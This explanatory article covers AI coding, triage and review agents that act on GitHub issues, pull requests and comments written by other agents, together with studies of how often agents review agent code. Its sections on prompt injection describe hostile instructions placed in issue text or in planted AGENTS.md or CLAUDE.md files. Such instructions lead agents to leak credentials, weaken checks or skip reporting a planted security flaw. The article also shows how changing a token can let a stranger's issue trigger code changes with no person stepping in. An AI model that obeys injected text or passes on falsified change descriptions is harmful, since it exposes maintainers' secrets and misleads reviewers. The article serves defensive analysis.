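# When AI agents act on issues, pull requests and review comments written by other agents

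## How an issue, a pull request or a comment becomes an agent's input

GitHub is a website where programmers store each project's code in a repository and discuss changes to it. On a public project, anyone with an account can post an issue, which is a report or a request, or open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. A pull request has a title, a description and a discussion, and the change enters the project when someone merges it. For most of GitHub's history, people wrote issues and pull requests for other people to read.

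AI agents now write some of the text in issues, pull requests and comments, and act on some of it. A coding agent reads a repository, edits code, runs commands and can open pull requests. A review agent comments on a pull request, approves it or rejects it. A triage agent reads new issues or pull requests and labels, answers or routes them. Text counts as agent-authored if an AI agent wrote it, whichever account posted it. Agents increasingly read each other's work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that AI reviews of agent-authored pull requests grew more than a hundredfold between the first and third quarters of 2025.

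Many of these agents run inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, which are called workflows. A file in the repository defines each workflow, an event such as a new issue starts it, and it runs on a machine called a runner. AI companies publish ready-made components for adding their agents to workflows. For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's component, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

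### One bug, from report to merge

Suppose that a small open-source library for handling dates crashes on 29 February. Where the example below names Copilot, GitHub's family of AI tools, the permissions are the ones GitHub documents for it.

A user who hit the crash posts an issue. The maintainer doesn't know this user, who may well have told a coding agent to write the report. The issue starts a workflow that passes the title and body to a triage agent. This agent has permission to write to issues and can do little else. It adds the label "bug" and posts a comment guessing that the library's leap-year check is at fault.

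The maintainer skims the thread and assigns the issue to a coding agent. Copilot's coding agent can take a task from an issue, a pull request comment or a chat, and it uses the prompt, the comments and the repository's code as context. GitHub hides comments from the agent if they were written by users without write access (permission to change the repository), but the agent still sees the text of the issue, because that text is the task. So the coding agent reads a stranger's report, along with the triage agent's guess if the triage agent's account has write access. The coding agent can do much more than the triage agent could. It edits code and runs it in a temporary environment behind a firewall, pushes its changes to a single branch, and opens a draft pull request. In the description, it explains that the leap-year check was wrong and that the change corrects it.

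By default, an AI reviewer has already checked the code by then. Copilot's coding agent runs security scans on its own work, has Copilot code review examine it, and tries to resolve any problems they find before it finishes the pull request. Our maintainer has also installed a separate review agent. Such agents typically read the changed lines and the pull request's metadata, then post comments and suggested edits. The coding agent produced nearly everything the review agent reads, including the description of the bug. The review agent comments that the new check gets the year 1900 wrong.

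The review agent cannot change the code itself, so the maintainer writes one line asking the coding agent to address the review. The coding agent then reads the review agent's comment and pushes a revision. The maintainer authorized the revision, but nearly all the instructions came from the review agent.

The next step is merging, which GitHub reserves for a person when Copilot wrote the pull request. The coding agent cannot mark its draft as ready, approve it or merge it, and the user who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either. These limits apply only to Copilot, so a maintainer who runs another agent in a workflow has to set equivalent ones. In 2022 GitHub added a setting that controls whether workflows may approve pull requests, because a user could otherwise have a workflow supply the approval that a second person was supposed to give. GitHub kept counting such approvals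 by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

By the time the change is merged, the stranger's report has passed through a triage comment, a pull request description and a review, and it now appears under a more trusted name. Copilot's commits list Copilot as author and the developer who assigned the task as co-author, and GitHub marks them "Verified". The signature is good evidence that Copilot made the commit and that nobody altered it afterwards, but it doesn't show whose idea the change was. Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*, asks whether the order to Copilot comes from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it.

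### Three ways to start an agent

The imaginary bug reached its agents by assignment and by an event. A user can also ask an agent to act. These three routes differ in how much a person has seen before the agent starts.

A developer can tell a coding agent to look through the open issues and fix the easy ones without reading them first. The agent fetches the issues, often through a tool server, a program that gives agents tools using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It then works with whatever access the developer has given it, which can include private repositories and files on the developer's machine. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that malicious instructions in an issue can expose confidential files and access tokens (credentials that let a program act on GitHub with stated permissions), or lead to code running without the user's consent.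 Researchers at Orca Security demonstrated a version of this attack in Codespaces, GitHub's cloud workspaces. According to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026), instructions hidden in an issue could take control of the Copilot agent in a developer's workspace. Microsoft patched the flaw after Orca disclosed it.

When an agent has to be assigned an issue, a person can review that issue first and decline to assign it. GitHub lets only users with write access trigger Copilot's coding agent. This check depends on how carefully the person reads, and it fails if the agent receives text that the page does not display, so GitHub strips hidden characters and HTML comments from what it passes to Copilot. Visible text that the maintainer skimmed past still reaches the agent.

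An event can start an agent without anyone first looking at the text it will receive. The workflow file specifies an event, such as the opening of an issue, and every matching event then starts the agent. A stranger who posts an issue can therefore start a program on a runner, with a prompt that contains the stranger's own words. Copilot has a feature of this type, called automations. By default, automations ignore events from users without write access, but an owner can turn that off, and GitHub acknowledges that untrusted text could then become part of the prompt. It also acknowledges that an issue or pull request opened by one automation could trigger another.

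GitHub requires human approval at some points on this route. Since 2021, someone with write access to the repository has had to approve workflow runs on pull requests from first-time contributors. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reported that since 28 July 2026, in public repositories, GitHub has also held runs it identifies as potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them. The 2021 rule covers only pull requests, so it doesn't apply to a workflow that starts when a newcomer opens an issue.

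Outsiders normally open pull requests from a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. GitHub withholds the repository's stored secrets from workflows that a fork's pull request starts through the ordinary `pull_request` event, but makes them available through a similar event called `pull_request_target`. Maintainers who want an agent to review outside contributions automatically have a reason to choose `pull_request_target`, since the agent may need a secret key to reach its model. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) tells maintainers to use this event only when necessary and to make sure that user input cannot cause untrusted code to run.

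Requiring approval for every run would close the event route. However, Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval, which blocks every attack they studied, also denies honest contributors a review, and that granting it restores the exposure. Approvers would therefore have to notice the attack themselves.

### Prompt injection

All three routes put outside text into a language model's input. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives inside something the agent fetched or received while working, such as an issue.

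The weakness comes from how language models take input. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes what should come next from the whole sequence. That sequence includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of the issue. Developers separate these parts with markers and train the model to give them different weight, so that it summarises or analyses a fetched document rather than obeying it. Training makes this likely but cannot guarantee it, because a sentence in the issue affects the output through the same computation as a sentence in the request.

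A program can send a database its command and a customer's data through separate channels, and the database will then never execute the data, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Telling the agent to ignore everything in the issue would make it useless, because the issue describes the bug. The agent has to let the text influence what it does in some ways but not in others, and it has to tell these apart by their meaning.

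Isbarov and colleagues ran demonstration attacks in real GitHub workflows, on temporary repositories they had created. Across nine models, attacks placed in the text of an issue or pull request worked in 4 of 30 combinations of attack and model, all against GPT-4o mini and two of Google's Flash models. This is a real improvement on earlier results, in which more or less any model would follow a planted sentence. But they ran each attack only five times, and they calculate that five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. They also used a fixed set of attacks, so the test gives little idea of what a patient attacker could do by rewording them.

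The same researchers had far more success with instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load as project guidance. When the attacker's pull request added one of these files, the attack worked in 14 of 18 combinations; only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks tried on them. The failed trust decision was in the software around the model, which loaded a file from an unmerged pull request and presented it as guidance from the project's owner. A model that has learned to defer to the owner will then defer to the attacker, and better training against instructions in issue text doesn't prevent this.

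### Who GitHub takes the author to be

If a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, a maintainer can try to filter posts by author. GitHub attributes every post to an account, and a workflow can check that account before it starts an agent.

The account that posts an issue, pull request or comment only roughly indicates who or what wrote it. GitHub intends user accounts for people but allows accounts that exist to automate activity, which it calls machine users. A GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub and installed on a repository, can act as itself or on behalf of a user. When it acts as itself, GitHub attributes the activity to the app, usually under a name ending in "[bot]". When it acts on behalf of a user, the post appears under that user's name and picture with a small badge for the app. Some coding agents post under their user's login, marked only by a line in the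 text. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb judged the login alone too unreliable for identifying agent-authored pull requests, so they also searched for those lines.

GitHub also labels each comment with its author's relation to the repository. The labels include owner, member of the organisation that owns the repository, collaborator, contributor (someone with an earlier commit there) and none. Workflows often use these labels to restrict access, for instance by starting the agent only for members and collaborators. This blocks comments posted by strangers, but a stranger's text can still reach the agent when a trusted account repeats it. A bot with collaborator status that answers the public often repeats such text. In one of Google's repositories, this let a public agent start a privileged one.

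Copilot's automations show how the labels can mislead without any attack. GitHub attributes a pull request opened by an automation to the person who created the automation, so that they cannot approve it, just as they could not approve a pull request they had written. But the agent's text then appears under the name of a person who presumably has write access, and a gate that checks for write access would presumably let it through.

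### Tokens, and the rule against self-triggering

An agent can only do what its access token permits. Two kinds of token matter most here.

Every workflow job gets a built-in token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. GitHub creates a new one when the job starts and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. The workflow file can restrict the token further, so a job that only needs to open issues can have permission only to write issues. Once the file lists any permissions, GitHub sets nearly all the unlisted ones to no access. Until February 2023, the token could read and write by default. GitHub (2023) then made read-only the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged, so an older project may still give the token write access by default.

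*Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a personal access token can do whatever its owner can do, within the limits set when the owner created it. The older "classic" type can access every repository in the organisations its owner has access to, as well as the owner's personal repositories. The newer fine-grained type can be limited to chosen repositories and permissions. Either type can remain valid for months after the job that uses it ends. If an injected instruction takes over an agent that holds the built-in token, the damage is limited to one repository and the token expires within hours. With a classic personal token, the damage can extend to projects unrelated to the issue. GitHub's product for running agents in workflows used to require a personal token, and *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* describes the switch to the built-in token as a way to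 limit what a compromised workflow can do.

The choice of token also determines whether one agent can start another. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, events created with the built-in token generally don't start new workflow runs. For example, if a workflow pushes code with that token, the push won't start a second workflow that normally runs on every push. GitHub does this to prevent recursion, since a workflow that comments whenever someone comments would otherwise keep triggering itself.

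There are two exceptions:

- Dispatch events always start a run. These are explicit requests to run a workflow, so a loop is less likely to arise by accident. A request of this kind can carry up to 65,535 characters of input, which is plenty of room for one agent to pass text to the next.
- Opening, updating or reopening a pull request creates runs that wait for approval from a user with write access. Other pull request events, such as adding a label, still start nothing.

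The second exception, in place since 11 June 2026, allows a pull request made with the built-in token to run workflows after approval. Before then, such a pull request started no workflows, and maintainers sometimes merged one by accident without any automated tests having run. GitHub still requires approval because generated code should not automatically start workflows that may have access to sensitive information (*Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*, 2026).

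Events created with a personal access token or a GitHub App's own token start workflows, and pull requests created with them skip the approval step. GitHub recommends these tokens for triggering one workflow from another. The rule depends on the credential, not on whether a machine was acting. A personal token acts as its owner, so GitHub treats a label added with it as the owner's.

Suppose the date library has a second workflow that starts a coding agent whenever an issue receives the label "bug". If the triage agent adds the label with the built-in token, the coding agent does not start until a person steps in. But the maintainer might change one line of the workflow file to give the triage agent a personal token, perhaps because the labels did not seem to be working. The same label then starts the coding agent, and a stranger's issue leads to new code without anyone stepping in.

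The rule prevents runs from starting, but it doesn't limit what an agent reads once something else has started it. A comment that the triage agent posts with the built-in token doesn't trigger a run, but it stays in the thread, and a coding agent that the maintainer starts a week later may read it.

### Errors and injected instructions

Text that reaches an agent this way can cause harm whether or not its writer intended it. GitHub warns that Copilot could leak sensitive information "either accidentally or due to malicious user input".

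In the accidental case, the triage agent might guess wrong about the crash on 29 February, which really comes from a time-zone conversion. The coding agent starts from the guess, rewrites a leap-year check that was fine, adds a test that passes, and describes the bug as fixed. The review agent compares the change with the description and finds that they match. After the merge, the library still crashes. Every agent stayed within its permissions, and a gate on authors would not have blocked any of them. The error survived because each agent treated the previous agent's text as established. A check against something outside the thread, such as running the library with the date set to 29 February, would have stopped it.

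An injected instruction spreads because an agent follows it. Suppose the issue tells any agent that reads it to copy a credential into a public comment. An agent could find the real cause of the crash and still leak the credential. An agent that refuses the instruction would prevent the leak, as would a job that holds no credential worth copying or a gate that keeps a stranger's issue from starting the agent.

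An injected instruction can become an ordinary false statement by the time it reaches the next agent. A coding agent that has followed an instruction to weaken a check may then write an ordinary description of an ordinary-looking change. The review agent that reads this description receives a false statement from an account it has reason to trust, but no instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands will pass it. Isbarov and colleagues demonstrated an attack that looks like an error from the start. Their pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that excluded flaws of that kind from the review. Claude reviewed the code and did not report the flaw, a result that a careless review could also have produced. They could attribute the miss to the file because Claude found the flaw when they ran the same review without it.

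## How often agents review other agents' pull requests

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb examined pull requests and reviews on public GitHub from 1 January 2024 to 15 April 2026 to find out how often AI agents review pull requests written by agents. They identified 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests, and an AI product had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In most of these cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

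### Finding the agents

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb started from CodAGE, a dataset of GitHub events linked to coding agents. A loose first search found 4,563,819 pull requests that agents might have written, and the researchers kept only those with firmer evidence. For some products, the evidence was a line in the text, such as the co-author credit that Anthropic's Claude Code adds. For others, an account that only the vendor controls was enough.

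The researchers did not accept a branch name alone as evidence that an agent wrote a pull request. A branch is a separate line of changes within a repository, and agents often give theirs a recognisable prefix, such as "codex/" for OpenAI's Codex, but anyone can use that prefix. Mostly for this reason, the researchers set aside 1.73 million candidates, 38% of the pool. Some of these must have been real agent work. If all of them were, and no AI product reviewed any of them, the 8.8% figure would drop to 5.4%. If AI products reviewed them often, it would rise.

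Reviews were much easier to attribute because the main review agents post from their vendors' accounts, so the count probably misses far more agent authors than agent reviewers. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb treat their totals as minimums and apply the 8.8% only to the pull requests they could attribute.

### Who reviews whom

AI products reviewed their own changes on 208,145 pull requests (same-product review). A different product reviewed the change on 45,269 pull requests (cross-product review), or 1.6% of the agent-authored total. Both kinds of review occurred on 4,773 pull requests. The table shows the main combinations. Devin and Cursor are also coding agents, while CodeRabbit only reviews.

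| Author | Reviewed by its own product | By Copilot | By Codex | By Gemini Code Assist | By CodeRabbit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 166,442 | (own) | 4,772 | 956 | 1,627 |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 18,114 | (own) | 8,995 | 5,270 |
| Devin | 3,811 | 656 | under 500 | under 500 | under 500 |
| Cursor | 0 | 1,000 | under 500 | 593 | 516 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 956 | under 500 | 501 | 716 |

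Copilot both wrote and reviewed two-thirds of the agent-authored pull requests that received an AI review. Because this self-review runs by default, much of the total may reflect a product setting rather than maintainers' decisions. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb focus on cross-product review for a similar reason. Codex wrote 70% of the pull requests in that group, and Copilot was the most frequent reviewer.

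Two products can run on the same underlying model, and one product can run several models, but public records rarely show which model did the work. The 45,269 cross-product cases therefore can't be treated as that many independent second opinions.

Products do not seem to comment less on their own code. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on Copilot's pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed the same pattern, while Codex showed almost no difference. A small number of heavily discussed pull requests produced most of the gap. CodeRabbit's comments also varied with the author. It suggested restructuring working code in 35% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% of those on Copilot's. Differences in the code, or in the kinds of project that use each product, could explain this. These counts do not show whether the comments were right.

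In the first quarter of 2025, the researchers found 40 pull requests with same-product review and 57 with cross-product review. By the third quarter, the numbers had risen to 57,080 and 25,492. These are counts rather than rates, so the increase may largely reflect that agents were writing far more pull requests by then. For example, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, published in July 2025, covered 411,621 pull requests from Codex, which had come out only in mid-May. The researchers left the fourth quarter out of their comparison because its figures were incomplete.

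AI reviews usually arrive within minutes. The median time from opening a pull request to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes for cross-product review and 4.7 minutes for same-product review. This gap at least partly reflects which products do the reviewing. Copilot, which took a median of 17.7 minutes, does most of the same-product reviewing, while Google's Gemini Code Assist took about 30 seconds and reviews only other products' work in this data. The comparison is also limited because usable times were available for 79% of cross-product cases but only 32% of same-product ones. The study had no human reviews for comparison, but a maintainer who opens an AI-reviewed pull request an hour after it was submitted will often find the agent's review already there.

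### Whether people look as well

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only reviews by AI products. Several people may also have read a pull request counted as reviewed by an agent. The other 91% of pull requests may have had a human reviewer, an agent reviewer that left no signature, or no reviewer. So we can't conclude from the study that agents have replaced human reviewers.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines human and agent reviews together. Its data come from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. The study covers the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from agents. In total, 84% had no visible human involvement, though people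 may have read some of that code without leaving a review.

The same researchers then compared agent-authored and human-authored pull requests in repositories that had both:

| Recorded review | Agent-authored (9,616) | Human-authored (5,574) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Agents and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Adding the top two rows shows that 69.9% of agent-authored pull requests in these repositories had no visible human review, compared with 69.2% of human-authored ones. This similarity removes most of the support for the claim that people neglect agent code in particular. However, a person reviewing an agent's work usually does so alongside a review agent, whereas people were the only reviewers of one in six human-authored pull requests.

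A maintainer may have read a pull request with "no recorded review", because maintainers can merge a change without commenting, and Duma and colleagues counted a silent approval as no review. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

The human group in this comparison may also include pull requests written by agents. Of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labelled as human, Duma and colleagues removed 1,044, nearly one in six, after finding that automated agents had created them. They looked for bot-like account names and for product names in the descriptions, so agent-written code without these marks would have stayed in and made the two groups look more alike than they are. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) also warns about contamination in AIDev's human-labelled set.

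Even if the review rates are truly equal, more agent-written than human-written code could reach the project without any person having read it. Someone who writes a change has thought about it before it is reviewed, but a developer who launches an agent may not have read what it produced.

### Human comments that are commands

People sometimes comment on an agent's pull request to give an agent a command, such as an order to fix a failing check, rather than to evaluate the code. In the shared repositories, Duma and colleagues found that such commands made up 25.92% of human comments on agent-authored pull requests, compared with 1.63% on human-authored ones. They sorted the comments with text-matching rules that looked for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "update". When they checked 800 comments by hand, the rules had sorted 96.5% correctly.

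Part of this difference comes from who the comments are addressed to. Under these rules, a request to fix a test is an ordinary review comment when addressed to a human colleague but a command when addressed to Copilot, though the reviewer may have read the code just as closely. A person can also write a command after reading very little. The date library's maintainer wrote one line telling the coding agent to address the review agent's comments, and that line would count as human participation. The remaining comments don't necessarily reflect close reading either, since the category for human review includes "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

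The figure probably understates how many human comments agents acted on at the time. The pull requests in the sample date from before August 2025. According to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), GitHub changed Copilot on 5 August 2025 so that it acts only on comments that mention it by name. Before then, Copilot could treat a comment that did not name it as an instruction, and the text-matching rules would usually have missed such comments. Because reviewers now have to name Copilot, the measured share of commands would rise even if nothing else about their reviewing changed.

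### Why the two studies' rates differ so much

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that AI reviewed 8.8% of agent-authored pull requests. The equivalent figures from Duma and colleagues are 35% in the popular repositories and 65% in the shared ones. These figures combine pull requests reviewed only by agents with those reviewed by both agents and people.

The choice of repositories explains some of this. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb included public repositories of any size, and many of these presumably have a single owner who never installed a review agent. A project with more than 100 stars is more likely to have a review process, and a project with both human and agent contributors is even more likely to have one. A few busy projects can also dominate a dataset of pull requests, so one project's habits could noticeably change an overall percentage. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code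 Review* (2026) drew a pool of 19,403 pull requests from AIDev and found that a single repository supplied 39.3% of them.

The studies also identify agents differently. AIDev uses branch names as evidence that an author is an agent, but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb rejected that evidence. They counted twelve named AI products as reviewers. Duma and colleagues appear to have counted automated accounts more broadly, which could include older bots that don't use a language model.

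The measured rate also depends on what counts as a review. GitHub distinguishes formal reviews from ordinary comments in the discussion. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) applied both definitions to the same 33,596 pull requests that Duma and colleagues used. Only 24.2% had a formal review, but 39.7% had a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Duma and colleagues counted 39% as reviewed, so their count almost certainly includes ordinary comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb used only review events and the comments attached to reviewed code. A bot that posts its findings as an ordinary comment would therefore raise Duma and colleagues' rate but not Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's.

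The 8.8% figure is the better guide to agent-authored pull requests across public GitHub, though many agents leave no signature. For a well-known project that takes contributions from both people and agents, the 65% figure is a better guide. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* also cites a study by He and colleagues that found automated review had overtaken human review in repositories that adopted coding agents.

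### Human review after mid-2025

Duma and colleagues studied pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, when many projects had only just started using coding agents. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,860 repositories with both human-authored and agent-authored pull requests through February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agent-authored pull requests without any human review. By February 2026, this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human-authored ones.

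That is a large improvement, but it depends on a broad definition of review. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests and counted one as reviewed even if its author was the only person in the thread. This probably explains part of the gap between their 14% for human-authored changes and the 69% that Duma and colleagues found with no visible human review.

Who counts as the author matters even more when an agent wrote the code. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under the account of the developer who launched them, so the "author" in the thread may be a person checking an agent's work. Averaged across projects, Agarwal and colleagues found the following among merged pull requests:

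| People in the review thread | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| Someone besides the author | 25.4% | 48.0% |

(The "nobody" figures are higher than 12% and 14% because they cover the whole period and give every project equal weight, however few pull requests it has.)

If the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent-authored pull requests had independent human review, compared with 48% of human-authored ones. If that developer counts instead as the author, using the agent as a tool, the figure drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both interpretations defensible. The developer's review helps somewhat to catch a coding agent's slips, since the developer didn't write the code. It is less useful for catching a mistake in the task itself. For example, a maintainer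 who believed the triage agent's guess about leap years would probably approve a fix based on that guess.

Projects also seem to choose which agent-authored changes to review. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agent-authored test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that restructured code and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that maintainers decide what to review based on perceived risk. Skipping review of tests may be unwise, though, because maintainers and agents later rely on those tests to decide whether other changes work.

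A person in the thread may also be paying less attention than before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. In pull requests that a person had reviewed, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. The fall appeared both in code where the researchers detected AI use and in code where they did not. The two groups had different review rates, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors had produced it. The drop in comments is suggestive rather than conclusive, because comments per line would also fall if changes got longer while reviewers wrote as many comments as before.

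It is also unclear whether people review agent code more carefully as they gain experience. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues followed individual reviewers of agent code and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if projects now require a person to review more agent-authored changes and each person reviews them less closely.

### Who bears the cost

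For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. One respondent described a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the work left to the reviewer when a change looks finished but nobody has explained its purpose, tested it properly or agreed to maintain it.

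Many reviewers try to shift that work back to the submitter. Two-thirds said they wanted passing tests before they would start on an AI-authored pull request, and 57% wanted a clear description. The most common reason for putting one off, chosen by 65%, was a vague, generic AI-written description. For a change described as restructuring code without altering its behaviour, 52% would probably accept a person's version without further explanation if the tests passed, but only 20% would accept an AI's. The question about the human version always came first, and the AI question put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues regard the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship alone.

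Volunteers reported these habits themselves, and people who feel strongly about AI contributions may have been more likely to answer. Still, the answers help explain why maintainers would give some of the reviewing to an agent. When asked about newcomers who seemed to be submitting AI-generated code and moving on, 30% of respondents said they would require automated screening before a person looked at the code. Of the 200 who described changes in their own practice, 18 already used AI tools to review or sort pull requests before a human review.

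## What review agents catch, miss and pass on

A review agent can leave a project with a bug in two ways, neither of which requires an attacker. It can miss a defect, as when the date library's review agent accepted a leap-year fix for what was really a time-zone problem. It can also report a defect that isn't there, and a coding agent can then break working code by trying to fix it. A human author who knows the code can take a few minutes to reply that the comment is wrong, but a coding agent that has been told to address the review may make the change anyway.

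Either failure is hard to measure on real pull requests because nobody has a complete list of their defects. Researchers can only record how people reacted to the comments. Experiments with planted defects or hidden tests have a known right answer, but their code is more artificial.

### Reactions on real pull requests

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers developers' replies to 31,073 CodeRabbit comments in 239 public repositories, up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the other 7.3% with colleagues.

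In 42% of rejections, CodeRabbit's suggestion was valid but the developer didn't want it, for example because the code was a prototype and needed no error handling yet. Another 43.3% of rejected comments, or about 24% of all comments in the sample, were false positives, where CodeRabbit reported a problem that didn't exist. In 43% of the false positives, CodeRabbit did not understand how the wider system behaves. For example, it warned that a page would keep loading results forever, and the developer replied that the server decides when to stop. In another 43%, it misread the code it was commenting on.

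These rates cover only comments that got a reply, which were 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit left. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can just push the fix, so the sample probably overstates rejection. The labelling is also biased toward rejection, because GPT-5.1 labelled nearly all the replies and its instructions made "rejected" the default. A developer who answered CodeRabbit with a question would usually have counted as rejecting the comment. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years.

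Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, avoided the problem of missing replies by checking what happened to the code. They looked at suggestions that included replacement code and counted one as adopted if the merged version had moved closer to it. Across 300 projects, code authors adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Part of this gap may come from people being choosier, since they included replacement code in 21% of their review conversations, compared with 57% for AI agents. A suggestion also counted as unadopted if the code author fixed the reported problem in a different way. That happened with 24% of a sample of unadopted AI suggestions, while another 29% were not adopted because the suggested code was wrong.

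These adoption rates are weak evidence about agents reviewing agents. Of the 155,397 conversations that an AI reviewer started, only 928 concerned code from an agent's account, and in 94% of those, the same product had written and reviewed the code. Zhong and colleagues did not report adoption separately for agent-authored code, but they did report how often a conversation ended in a related code change straight after the first reviewer's comments. It did so in 30.9% of cases when agents reviewed agents and 24.5% when agents reviewed people. The difference is consistent with coding agents complying more readily than people, but 928 conversations is a small group, and some of the "human" code must also have come from agents that post under their users' names.

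Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, did study agent-authored pull requests, drawing 3,109 with review comments from the AIDev dataset. They compared outcomes for the 2,456 on which reviewers had only commented, without formally approving the change or asking for revisions:

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open |
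| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| More agents than people | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| More people than agents | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The table is weak evidence for Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that review agents cannot replace human reviewers, though the conclusion may be true. A person normally has to merge a pull request, and "agents only" means that no person commented on it. Maintainers may have ignored many of these pull requests because they didn't want the changes, whatever the review agent wrote. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also warns that studies based on AIDev have reached opposite results on acceptance, depending on which agents and repositories they included.

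The same study estimated how much of the agents' feedback was worth reading. Comments counted as signal if they contained keywords for serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws, or for important ones, such as poor performance and hard-to-maintain code. Two researchers checked the matches. Each pull request's score is the share of its comments that counted as signal, so one warning about a crash and four remarks about variable names would give 20%. Of the 98 agent-only pull requests that were closed unmerged, 59 scored 30% or less.

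Chowdhury and colleagues take this as evidence that noisy reviews contribute to abandonment. But they did not score reviews of any merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. The score also measures a comment's topic, not its accuracy, so CodeRabbit's false warning about endless loading might well have counted as signal. GitHub's security scanner reviewed 36 of the 98 pull requests in this group, more than any other reviewer, and it is a different kind of tool from a language model that reads the whole change.

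### Missed defects and shared blind spots

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) ran AI reviewers on changes to instruction files from real pull requests in which human reviewers had flagged flaws. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, found 3.9% of those flaws and Claude found 3.2%. Codex did worse, partly because about a third of its reviews were short dismissals that didn't address the file's content.

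Scoring AI reviewers against human comments gives them no credit for real flaws that the people overlooked. Instruction files are also an unusually hard test, because many of their flaws are false statements about the project. Even so, some of the misses were bad. One file referred to a directory that did not exist. The human reviewer noticed this, but OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly. Every coding agent that later loads such a file starts with false information about the project.

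A review agent might be especially likely to miss a defect if it runs on the same model that wrote the code. If the model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write that rule into the date library and then approve it in review. The strength of this effect matters because same-product review is the most common kind of agent-on-agent review.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex) review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Nobody planted the bugs, so these were mistakes the models really make, although contest problems are much more self-contained than pull requests. The reviewer could not run the code. It returned either the original program or a corrected one, and hidden tests then checked the result. From the published counts one can work out how many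 drafts each reviewer repaired and how many it broke:

| Draft by | Reviewed by | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, then 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, then 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, then 91.4% |
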